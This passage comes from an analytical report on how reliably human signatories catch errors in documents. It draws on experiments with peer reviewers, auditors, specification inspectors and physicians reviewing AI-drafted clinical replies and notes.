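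A signatory may also have better access to the evidence than a peer reviewer. Reviewers usually do not see a study's original data or protocol, as *Subconscious value influences on science* points out, so they struggle to detect fabricated results. A company officer can ask for the accounts behind a figure, and a lawyer can open a cited case. This access helps a lot with wrong numbers and invented sources, but much less with many of the errors in these experiments, such as conclusions that did not follow from the reported results, because a reader could find those in the manuscript itself.

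The experiments are therefore most informative about flaws of method and reasoning. It seems reasonable to start by estimating that a knowledgeable reader who spends about two hours on a research paper will catch 25–35% of these flaws. This estimate does not cover fabricated citations. Peer reviewers let some of those through, but the trials did not measure how often.

People who sign off on documents may catch more or fewer errors than these reviewers did, depending on how well they know the subject. Most peer reviewers have no training in reviewing, and the BMJ trial used papers from outside its reviewers' specialities, although Schroter and colleagues chose topics that apply to all areas of health care. A pharmacist who signs a drug policy probably knows more about its content than those reviewers knew about their papers, while an executive who signs a technical specification may know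 less.

The comparison is harder because each paper contained nine major errors, which BMJ reviewers do not usually see. Some reviewers searched for the original articles, realised that someone had corrupted the text and looked harder for mistakes, while others found the originals and assumed that the papers must be good. In a cleaner document, reviewers would have less reason to stop early, but also less reason to become suspicious. Tests of AI reviewers offer little help. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no clear sign that a blatant error draws attention away from others nearby, but every paper in its test contained four planted errors, and AI reviewers, unlike people, are not under pressure to return to other work.

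The experiments also did not count false alarms. Schroter and colleagues measured errors found, review quality, time taken and recommendations, but not how often a reviewer objected to something correct. Real papers also have their own weaknesses, and reviewers got no credit for spotting those. Greenhalgh complained that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a search for errors, when much of it is interpretation and judgement. This is a fair criticism of the trials as a measure of peer review as a whole, but it matters less for sign-off, where the signatory is supposed to make sure that the content is right.

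The published summaries of these experiments don't compare errors of omission with errors of commission. Changes made to papers after review offer some indirect evidence. In a pilot study in the Peer Review Congress collection, Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff compared the submitted and published versions of seven articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine* and identified 206 substantive changes. About 46% dealt with missing information, while fewer than 7% corrected inaccuracies. Reviewers and editors together can evidently spot many omissions, perhaps because they know what a clinical paper normally contains. The counts don't give a catch rate for either kind of error, since nobody knows how many of each the submitted versions contained.

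## Planted errors in audit files and written specifications

Company audits are closer to sign-off than peer review is, because an accounting firm signs an opinion on its client's accounts and is answerable for it. Staff auditors, the most junior rank, do much of the testing. A senior reviews their work, a manager reviews it again, and a partner signs the opinion. These reviewers also get far more practice than most peer reviewers. Audit managers spend more than half their time on review, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*.

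Audit reviewers check workpapers, the documents that record what the auditors tested and concluded. For example, an auditor who tests whether a client's sales are real would note which invoices she picked, what she compared them with and what she found.

In the 1990s and early 2000s, several researchers planted errors in sets of workpapers and asked auditors to review them. They usually distinguished between mechanical and conceptual errors. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) defines a mechanical error as a wrong calculation, or a number copied wrongly from elsewhere in the file, and a conceptual error as a misapplied test or a misread result. For example, an auditor makes a mechanical error if she adds up her invoices incorrectly, and a conceptual error if she finds that a third of them lack any proof of delivery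 but decides that no further work is needed. A reviewer can catch the first error by redoing the sum, but has to understand what the test was for to catch the second.

### Which reviewers find which errors

Robert Ramsay (1994) found that seniors were better than managers at finding mechanical errors, while managers were better at finding conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, with staff auditors better at finding mechanical errors and seniors better at finding conceptual ones. As auditors are promoted, they seem to pay more attention to judgement and less to arithmetic.

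This is awkward for organisations that rely on their most senior expert to sign. The chief pharmacist may be the best person to notice that a monitoring plan makes no medical sense, but a junior colleague who looks up doses every day may be more likely to notice that the draft lists 20 mg where the label lists 10 mg.

Doing the work also seems to help people review it. Carrasco (2016) found that staff auditors who had first prepared basic audit tests caught more planted mechanical errors than staff who only reviewed. If AI takes over the drafting, future reviewers may get less of this practice. The experiment measured a short-term benefit, though, not how quickly an experienced reviewer's skill would fade.

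Knowledge of the client's industry may matter more than rank. In *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) tested seniors and managers within and outside the industry they specialised in. Each rank showed its usual strength within that industry, but neither was effective at detecting errors outside it. These were qualified auditors looking at ordinary audit files, so the result should worry any organisation that lets a general manager sign a technical document.

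Reviewers may also struggle when they don't know who prepared the work. *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) found that reviewers who did not know the preparer redid more of the work but caught no more wrong decisions about individual items. On complex tasks, reviewers who knew the preparer were better at catching wrong overall conclusions, perhaps because they knew that person's usual mistakes. A reviewer might learn an AI system's habits in the same way, but would have to relearn them whenever the supplier replaced the model.

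### Whether reviewers catch half of the errors

Gold and colleagues, summarising the earlier experiments, say that catch rates rarely exceed 50%, even in highly simplified settings. That figure is a rough upper limit rather than an average, so typical rates could be 30% or 45%.

Gold and colleagues cite Owhoso and colleagues for a catch rate of 75% among industry specialists and for rates below 50% in more realistic settings. The two figures are consistent if the lower one includes auditors working outside their industry, who did badly, or other kinds of errors. The 75% applies to errors common in the specialists' own industry, and they had presumably seen such errors before.

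The abstracts of the other studies behind the 50% figure support it only loosely, because they compare groups of reviewers without giving percentages. Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, describe their accuracy rates as consistent with earlier research. The figure therefore rests mainly on Gold and colleagues' reading of the literature, in a paper marked as preliminary.

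Read cautiously, the results suggest that professional reviewers catch somewhat under half of the planted errors in a file, and up to three quarters when the errors are typical of a field they know well. That is better than the quarter to a third that peer reviewers reported. But the two groups faced different errors, and a wrong sum is easier to prove than a flaw in a trial's design. The auditors also knew they were taking part in research, and they reviewed a small file instead of the thousands of pages a large audit can produce.

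### What a second reviewer adds

Bamber and Ramsay gave a realistic set of workpapers to 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm. A senior's review combined with a manager's was more effective than either review alone. This is to be expected, because a combined list of errors can't be shorter than the longer of the two lists.

Harding and Trotman's comparison is more useful because all the groups were pairs. A staff auditor paired with a senior did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. Evidently, a second reviewer adds more if he tends to find different errors from the first. For an AI-drafted policy, this suggests pairing the chief pharmacist with someone who does different work, such as a ward nurse, rather than with another senior pharmacist.

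The researchers created these pairs by having each person review alone and then merging the results. In a real firm, the manager usually sees what the senior has already done, which can make the manager's review less useful. Owhoso and colleagues compared merged pairs with real teams. When working within their industry, the real teams found fewer mechanical errors than the merged pairs but did as well on conceptual ones. Outside their industry, they did worse on both.

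One plausible explanation is that managers skip the arithmetic once they know a senior has checked it. If so, a second signature adds less than a second independent review would. Organisations could avoid this by having both people review the draft before either sees the other's comments, but this would take more time.

### Dividing the work by type of error

Auditing guides of the 1990s recommended that seniors and managers, who have different strengths, each concentrate on what they do best. Bamber and Ramsay tested this by telling half of their participants to look only for the kind of error that suited their rank, while the other half looked for all kinds.

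The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate and took longer on average. Bamber and Ramsay advised firms to be careful about introducing this division of labour.

Reviewers may have done worse with the narrower task because mechanical and conceptual errors are easier to find together. A total that doesn't match the ledger may lead a reviewer to ask whether the test was the right one, and someone told to ignore totals would lose that clue. The auditors may also have been unused to such a narrow review, since surveys at the time suggested that reviewers commonly looked for everything. If unfamiliarity was the main cause, the disadvantage might shrink with practice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it tested one firm's staff in a single review.

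### Confidence and silence

Reviewers don't seem to know how much they miss. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, compared auditors' confidence in their judgements about errors with how often they were right. A well-calibrated auditor who is 80% sure of each of ten judgements should be right about eight of them. The auditors were overconfident. Seniors were no better calibrated than staff, and calibration did not differ between mechanical and conceptual errors.

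A signatory's confidence that they checked a document thoroughly is therefore weak evidence that it has no errors. An overconfident reviewer who follows the usual advice to review a draft until satisfied with it will stop too early.

An error may survive even after someone notices it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors at German firms to imagine finding a serious error after the formal review had ended but before the client published its accounts. The researchers varied whether the auditor or a colleague had made the error, and whether the office treated mistakes as a normal part of work or blamed people for them.

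Auditors were more willing to report their own mechanical errors than a colleague's, but only in the office that blamed people for errors. The office's attitude affected their willingness to report a colleague's mechanical errors but not their own. Neither effect appeared for conceptual errors. The participants only described what they would do, and auditors might find it harder to speak up in practice. They might be more willing to report errors in AI drafts, because doing so wouldn't embarrass the drafter, though it might embarrass a colleague who had already signed off the draft.

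### Faults in real signed audits

Regulators' inspections show what gets past these layers in practice. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), examines parts of selected audits after the firm has signed. Its most serious category of finding, the Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm signed its opinion without obtaining enough appropriate evidence to support it, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

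Inspectors examined parts of 780 public company audits in 2025 and found such deficiencies in 23% of them, down from 38% in 2024, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The rate was 8% at the Big Four, the largest US firms, and 58% at foreign firms outside the global networks. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, where the 2025 rate was 66%, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

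The percentages below, which show recent changes at the six largest US firms, come from the PCAOB and from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
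| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency means that the auditors' work was inadequate, not necessarily that a figure was wrong. If an auditor accepts a client's $4 million estimate of its bad debts without testing the data behind it, the audit is deficient even if the estimate is right. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led the client to restate its accounts. The six firms in the table also had 312 audits reviewed in total, of which about 39 were deficient.

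The other 38 sets of accounts may also have contained errors. A restatement happens only if someone does the missing work and finds a serious error, and the PCAOB says its inspectors typically lack the information to judge whether there is one. Still, the gap between 39 and one shows why escaped errors and inadequate reviews should be counted separately. For example, a lawyer's review of a brief is worthless if the lawyer opens none of the cases it cites, even though the citations may all be sound.

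The 23% figure is also not a catch rate, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewers had already corrected. It isn't a good estimate for audits in general either, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky, which raises the rate, and examine only parts of each one, which lowers it.

Some observers doubt that the latest improvement is real. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's about once in 14,000 times. If earlier trends had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14–17% instead of 8%. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The author suspects that the regulator has become more lenient towards the largest firms, but admits this is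 speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Deficiency rates also fell sharply at small US firms with much less political influence, from 53% to 32% among those that audit 100 or fewer companies. This is evidence against special treatment for the Big Four, but not against a general relaxation. Results outside the US were mixed. The PCAOB's rate fell from 76% to 58% for foreign firms outside the global networks but rose from 24% to 26% for foreign members of those networks. An international survey of audit regulators also found a slight rise in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. It seems best to treat the 8% as uncertain for now.

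PCAOB inspectors often fault auditors for how they test "controls with a review element", which are checks that depend on a manager at the client reviewing something. Auditors can easily confirm that the manager signed, but they find it much harder to establish that the manager would have noticed a mistake. A company that relies on human review of AI drafts faces the same difficulty.

### Experiments with software specifications

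A software requirements specification describes what a program must do. Reviewers read it before programmers start work, because an error found then is usually easy to fix. Unlike workpapers, a specification often has no source to check it against. A reviewer has to know what a pump is for, for example, to judge a requirement that it stop when the water level reaches two metres.

Catch rates seem to be no better for specifications than for audits. In 1992, Schneider, Martin and Tsai planted 99 errors in a requirements document for a railway control system and gave it to nine inspection teams. On average, a team found about 35% of the errors. All nine teams together found about 78%. They would have been expected to find 98% if their misses had been unrelated, so some errors were evidently hard for every team to find.

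Most later research has asked how people should read. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared three methods with 48 graduate students, who worked in teams of three:

- Ad hoc readers received a list of the types of error that occur in specifications, and no further help.
- Checklist readers also received detailed questions, such as whether all interfaces were clearly defined.
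- Scenario readers each received a different step-by-step procedure for finding one class of error.

A checklist might, for example, ask whether the document uses units consistently, which a reader can answer "yes" after a quick look. A scenario would tell the reader to list every quantity in the document, write down its unit each time it appears, and compare the entries, so the reader has to do written work before answering.

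Each student first read a specification alone, then met with their team to pool the results. One specification described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator, and the other described a car's cruise control. Scenario readers found the most errors, roughly 35% more than readers using the other methods, a gain that would raise a catch rate of 30% to about 40%. Checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers. The meetings produced no net benefit, because for every new error a team found in discussion, it failed to report about one that a member had found alone.

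Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies, in a paper also titled *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The professionals' rates differed from the students', but almost all the comparisons came out the same way.

The errors in these experiments were already in the documents or crept in while the researchers adapted them, rather than being planted. This makes the errors more realistic, but the catch rates are too high if the researchers missed any beyond the 42 they found in the water-level specification and the 26 in the cruise-control one. Teams that used scenarios for the first document also had to use them for the second, which weakens the comparison between methods because the researchers could not rule out that some of these teams were simply more able.

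Two replications did not reproduce the advantage. Sandahl and colleagues gave the same documents to 24 undergraduates in Sweden in 1998 and found no significant difference between scenarios and checklists. Which specification a student read explained more of the variation than the method did. Sandahl and colleagues suggested that their less experienced students may have lacked the skill to use the scenarios well. An earlier replication in Italy had also found no benefit from scenarios, although it confirmed that meetings added nothing.

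The evidence for scenarios is therefore mixed, and a signatory should not expect a gain of a third. Separate tasks sometimes helped readers of specifications but made auditors worse, perhaps because the instructions differed. Bamber and Ramsay told their auditors what to look for, while Porter and colleagues also told their readers how to look. If that is the reason, an organisation that splits a review between several people should give each of them a procedure as well as a topic.

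### When AI writes the program as well

Until recently, a specification was one of several places where people could catch a misunderstanding. The programmer writing the code would often notice that two requirements conflicted, or ask what should happen in a case the document didn't cover. If AI writes the code, perhaps no one will raise these problems. If the same AI also drafted the specification, the code will probably repeat any misunderstanding in it, so a match between the two is weak evidence that either is correct.

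In formal verification, a specification states a program's requirements in mathematical language. AI can write the program together with a proof that it meets the specification in every case, and separate software, called a proof checker, can confirm each step of the proof. People then have little need to read the code or the proof, but they do have to read the specification, because the checker can't confirm that it describes what they wanted.

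Suppose the hospital wants a program to recommend doses of the blood thinner, and an AI system writes a formal specification that caps the dose at 20 mg a day, repeating the mistake in the draft policy. A valid proof could then show that a program meets the specification even if it recommends 15 mg, which is 50% above the label's maximum. The same is true of a program that never requests a kidney test, if the specification doesn't require one.

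Omissions can be more dangerous in formal specifications than in ordinary documents. A programmer asked to sort a list of patients knows that nobody should disappear from it. But if a formal specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that returns an empty list would satisfy it. Similarly, a theorem whose conditions can never all be true at once can be proved correctly even though it applies to no real case.

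An advantage of this arrangement is that a reviewer can give each statement far more attention, because a specification may be a page long when the program runs to thousands of lines. Whether this makes up for the difficulty of formal language depends on how well people can read it.

The little evidence available is discouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people, some with experience of formal methods, to judge whether specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag would keep a player safe and let it complete its task. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept specifications, so they were more accurate on valid ones than on faulty ones. Like the auditors, they were overconfident, especially those who knew formal methods. The specifications used a specialised logic for describing events over time, and people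 might do better with a more familiar notation.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many errors people catch in requirements or formal statements written by AI. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could plant errors, such as a wrong limit or a missing condition, in AI-written specifications and ask engineers to approve or correct them. They could also test whether engineers do better when they check concrete cases, such as whether the specification would allow a dose of 15 mg, than when they only read the formal text.

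## Planted errors in documents drafted by AI

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Typically, a patient writes through an online portal, AI drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it if necessary, quickly signs off and sends it. An experiment with such replies is the closest available test of how many errors people catch in AI drafts.

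### Four faulty replies out of 18

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses when the message described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

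The researchers then checked whether the physicians' edits had dealt with the errors before the replies were "sent". For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the catch rate was 25–35%. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and the average physician missed two thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

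Medical Economics reports that 35–45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. That is seven to nine of the 20 physicians per draft, so 11 to 13 changed something. Only five to seven addressed the error, so roughly half of the edited replies were still faulty. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who edited a draft also found its error.

### What 20 physicians and four errors can show

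The sample is small. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for physicians in general runs from about 11% to 47%. If 7 of 20 catch it, the interval is 18–57%. Pooling all four errors gives a catch rate of about a third, with an interval of roughly 24–44%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 80 results were independent, and a physician who catches one error probably has a better chance of catching the others.

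These intervals also apply only to the four errors in the experiment, and physicians might catch 10% or 70% of some other kind. The similarity of the four catch rates is mildly reassuring, since the errors ranged from a misspelling to a missed emergency.

Physicians might catch more or fewer errors with real patients. Errors may be rarer in practice than the 4 in 18 that Biro and colleagues used, and rare errors are generally harder to catch. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of messages from simulated cancer patients in which about 7% of AI drafts risked severe harm or death.

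However, clinicians can ignore a draft and write their own reply. They used only about 12–36% of the drafts in the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed. At one site, 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing, compared with 35–45% in the experiment. Clinicians may therefore discard many bad drafts before the stage that Biro and colleagues tested.

All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show that the drafts caused the misses. A physician writing without a draft may also fail to recognise a blood clot from a patient's message.

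After sending their replies, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. Yet 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. Their opinion was reasonable given what they had noticed, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error. Biro and colleagues suggest that this general reliability made the physicians less vigilant, as research on automation bias would predict. A staff survey is a poor test of an AI tool's safety because people can't take into account errors they didn't notice.

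### Doctors asked to look for errors

Catch rates are higher in experiments where finding errors is the main task. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) asked two doctors to review 569 clinical texts, none drafted by AI. About half of the texts in the full test set contained a single planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, and the rest were correct. The doctors had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, identify the sentence and correct it.

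One doctor classified 80% of the texts correctly and the other 72%. Those are not catch rates, because a doctor who called every text correct would have scored almost 50%. The catch rates can be estimated from the results for each type of error, weighted by how common that type was in the full test set:

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts recognised as faulty | about 81% | about 71% |
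| Faulty texts in which the doctor found the right sentence | about 66% | about 66% |
| Correct texts marked as faulty | about 22% | about 28% |

The middle row is the most relevant to sign-off. A signatory who senses that something is wrong but picks the wrong sentence may make a correct statement wrong and leave the error in place. The false alarms also suggest that the doctors were quite suspicious, perhaps because so many of the texts contained errors.

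The two doctors did better on different kinds of text. In texts based on medical exam questions, the first doctor correctly identified the faulty sentence, or said there was none, 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the second. With real hospital notes, the second doctor was right 71% of the time and the first only 42%. An organisation that tested its reviewers on one kind of document could therefore choose the wrong person to sign off the other kind.

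Radiologists have also done well in such tests. *CorBenchX* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues inserted errors into chest X-ray reports. Radiologists in training detected the errors with 80% accuracy, and senior radiologists did better. As with the doctors' 80% and 72%, accuracy may also count correct reports recognised as correct, so the share of errors they caught could be different.

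Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested whether clinicians notice what an AI summary leaves out. The clinicians had summaries of hospital stays and clinic visits, along with the original records or transcripts, and were asked to highlight important missing material and then edit the summary. In 38 reviews without automated help, three clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review.

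The AI system that wrote the summaries made these omissions. Bedi and colleagues did not plant them, so the errors are realistic. But the list of omissions is debatable, because another AI model, GPT-5, decided which ones counted, using a human-written summary as a guide. When two clinicians labelled a sample of the documents, they did not fully agree with each other or with GPT-5 about what was missing. Some of the supposed misses may therefore be details that the reviewing clinician thought unimportant, in which case the true catch rate would be above 50%.

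The number of omissions was also unusually high. In the full set of hospital records, the average summary left out about 56 sentences that GPT-5 labeled important, compared with about six for clinic visits. With so many omissions to list, some clinicians may have stopped early, as some peer reviewers did.

### The dictated notes that seem to show review works

One much-quoted result appears to contradict the low catch rates. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other health care, says that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If signatories could achieve that reduction, sign-off would be a strong safeguard.

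The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, one that could plausibly affect a patient's care. In 2016, 144 physicians in Massachusetts and Colorado dictated 217 notes, which speech recognition software turned into text. A professional transcriptionist corrected each note before the physician reviewed and signed it, so two people worked on it between the first figure and the last. Zhou and colleagues compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

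| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician's signature | 21 | 7.8% |

The number of errors fell by 91% at the transcriptionist's stage and by 49% at the physician's. The physicians had only 41 errors left to find, so the 95% interval for their figure is wide, at about 34–64%. They removed a smaller share of errors overall, 29%, presumably because many were trivial slips that they did not notice or bother to fix.

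The transcriptionists therefore made most of the corrections behind the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. Correcting the text was their whole job, and they could compare it with the recording. Many of the software's mistakes were also obvious on the page, such as "cereal" for "serial" and "layman will try" for the drug lamotrigine. When an AI draft halves a dose, the sentence still reads normally, so the wording doesn't alert the reader to the error.

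The physicians had an advantage too, because they had dictated the notes and knew what they had meant to say. Even so, some seem to have barely looked at them. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. In another case, a physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed, but the software dropped "as needed" and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

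A hospital that replaces dictation with AI note-taking usually has no transcriptionist to check the draft. The fall of about half at the physician's stage is therefore a better guide to what sign-off would achieve than the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. Even that may be too optimistic, because physicians may find errors harder to recognise in notes they did not compose.

### Why the catch rates differ

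These results range from a quarter to two thirds, but the people involved were doing quite different things.

| What the reviewers did | Errors they could catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Edited and sent AI-drafted replies to patients | Planted factual errors and missed emergencies | 25–35% |
| Signed notes they had dictated | Clinically significant errors left by software and transcriptionists | 49% |
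| Searched AI summaries for missing material | Omissions made by the AI system | 50% |
| Looked for an error in short clinical texts | One planted wrong statement in about half of the texts | about 66% |

Averaging these figures would make little sense. One plausible reason for the pattern is that people catch more errors when finding them is their only task. A physician who answers a patient also has to decide what the patient needs and how to word the reply. The doctors in Ben Abacha and colleagues' test only had to look for a mistake, and they would soon have learned that mistakes were common.

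However, the experiments also differed in error type and document length, and two had only two or three reviewers. A fair test of this explanation would give all reviewers the same AI drafts and ask half to approve them and half to find the errors.

Ordinary sign-off is more like the first two rows of the table than the last two, because the person signing usually has other work to do and doesn't know whether the draft contains an error. For a short clinical document, 25–50% therefore seems a better starting estimate of the catch rate than two thirds.

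The range applies less well to legal, policy and business documents. Physicians who reviewed replies to patients had the patient's message in front of them, and their medical knowledge was enough to catch most of the errors. A lawyer has to open each case a brief cites to verify what the brief says about it, so she may check a smaller share of the claims. But she may also spend days on a brief, while a physician spends minutes on a reply. The clinical results are probably most useful for routine documents that one person approves quickly between other tasks, such as a standard letter or a minor policy update.

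### How many errors the drafts contain

The harm done by errors that reviewers miss also depends on how many errors the drafts contained. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined unedited notes from three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They ran the same 142 consultations through the products and obtained 565 notes. The consultations included recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American clinic visits and scenarios the researchers wrote.

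An AI model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The researchers discarded those the model rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. After this step, 618 possible errors remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of them.

Some of the errors were serious. One note gave half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified. Another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

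The 618 findings include repeats, since different searches often found the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that there are about 265 distinct errors, though a different way of grouping the findings gives 352 to 529. If there are 265, the average note contains about 0.5 errors and the average faulty note about 1.5, so many faulty notes would contain only one.

The 31.3% rate could be too high for hospitals that connect the scribe to patient records. None of the products had access to a record, and they often invented a patient's name, sex or a date. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. The rate also varied between products, from 21% to 42%. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, because they did not all receive the consultations in the same form.

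There are stronger reasons to think 31.3% is too low. The AI models had instructions to reject any error they could reasonably defend, and the figure leaves out errors that no search proposed. Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which errors had survived. They upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones in their samples genuine. This could mean that the models were too strict, or that clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

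In the samples that Fox and colleagues reviewed, between 28% and 97% of notes contained an error, depending on how strict the standard was. Combining an error count made by a strict standard with a catch rate measured by a lenient one would be a mistake. An organisation that counts only dangerous errors in its drafts needs to know how many of those its reviewers catch, not how many typing mistakes.

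### Missing facts and false statements

Omissions made up 23% of the errors that Fox and colleagues found, but 54–86% of those in the earlier audits they cite. In theory, reviewers seem likely to be much worse at noticing omissions than false statements. If they are, even careful sign-off would leave most of the errors in place.

The direct evidence doesn't show a gap between omissions and other errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, whereas AI checkers did far worse on omissions. Five to seven physicians caught each error, so the counts for omissions and other errors differ by two at most. With only 20 participants, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large gap.

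The omissions in that experiment may also have been easier to catch than most. The reply about the sick child didn't mention ketoacidosis, but it gave advice about stomach viruses that a physician could recognise as wrong. A single missing warning would be harder to catch in an otherwise sound reply.

The dictated notes allow a larger comparison, although only of single words and phrases. After the transcriptionists had finished, the notes had 174 missing-word errors and 99 added-word errors. The physicians reduced the first by 24% and the second by 18% in their review, so they were no worse at restoring words than at deleting them. But a missing word often breaks a sentence, which makes it easier to notice than a missing topic.

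Physicians can also find omissions when asked about them. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations for several types of error, including accidental omissions. According to Fox and colleagues, they reported omissions in 18% of the notes. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15% of the notes in their own search, which covered different notes and products. The similarity may be partly luck, but it suggests that physicians who remember the consultation can notice what is missing from the note.

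In all these cases, reviewers had a guide to what the document should contain, such as a patient's message, a full record or their own memory. Omissions are probably not much harder to catch under those conditions. The chief pharmacist who reviews the hospital policy on blood thinners may have no such guide. She would learn about the kidney test from the drug label if she read it through, but not if she only checked the dose. It is therefore safer to assume a lower catch rate for omissions in policies and specifications until someone measures it.

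### What careful editing costs

People who use AI to save time may not want to spend that time checking its work. In 2026, researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and compared AI-drafted replies with what clinicians would write. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, or left out a necessary question. One draft told a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that her medication might require a change of diet. Her physician replaced this advice and asked whether she could be pregnant.

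The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing such replies than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. They inferred this from how much the drafts would need to change and left measuring actual editing time to future work. Physicians who work with Tim Burdick, one of the researchers, say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Burdick guesses that a draft would help substantially only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it.

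Studies that measured time have found small savings or none. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which the effort of reviewing drafts might offset. In one live trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also calls the measured savings inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

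None of these studies links the time reviewers spent to the number of errors they caught, so a time saving could come from good drafts or from careless checking. The Dartmouth team reduced the estimated need for editing by 26% by adapting the AI to each physician's writing style. This would be an improvement if the drafts also contained fewer errors, but a draft that only sounded more like the physician could be easier to approve without much thought.

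Clinical notes take longer to review than messages. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study spent 11.4 minutes on each summary and still overlooked about half of the omissions. At that pace, a doctor would need nearly four hours to review 20 summaries.

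## Fabricated citations in court filings signed by lawyers

Lawyers have filed AI-fabricated citations hundreds of times. These should be among the easiest AI errors to catch before sign-off, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The resulting court orders are unusually informative because judges tend to ask who wrote the brief, who read it and who looked up the cases.

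### What Charlotin's database counts

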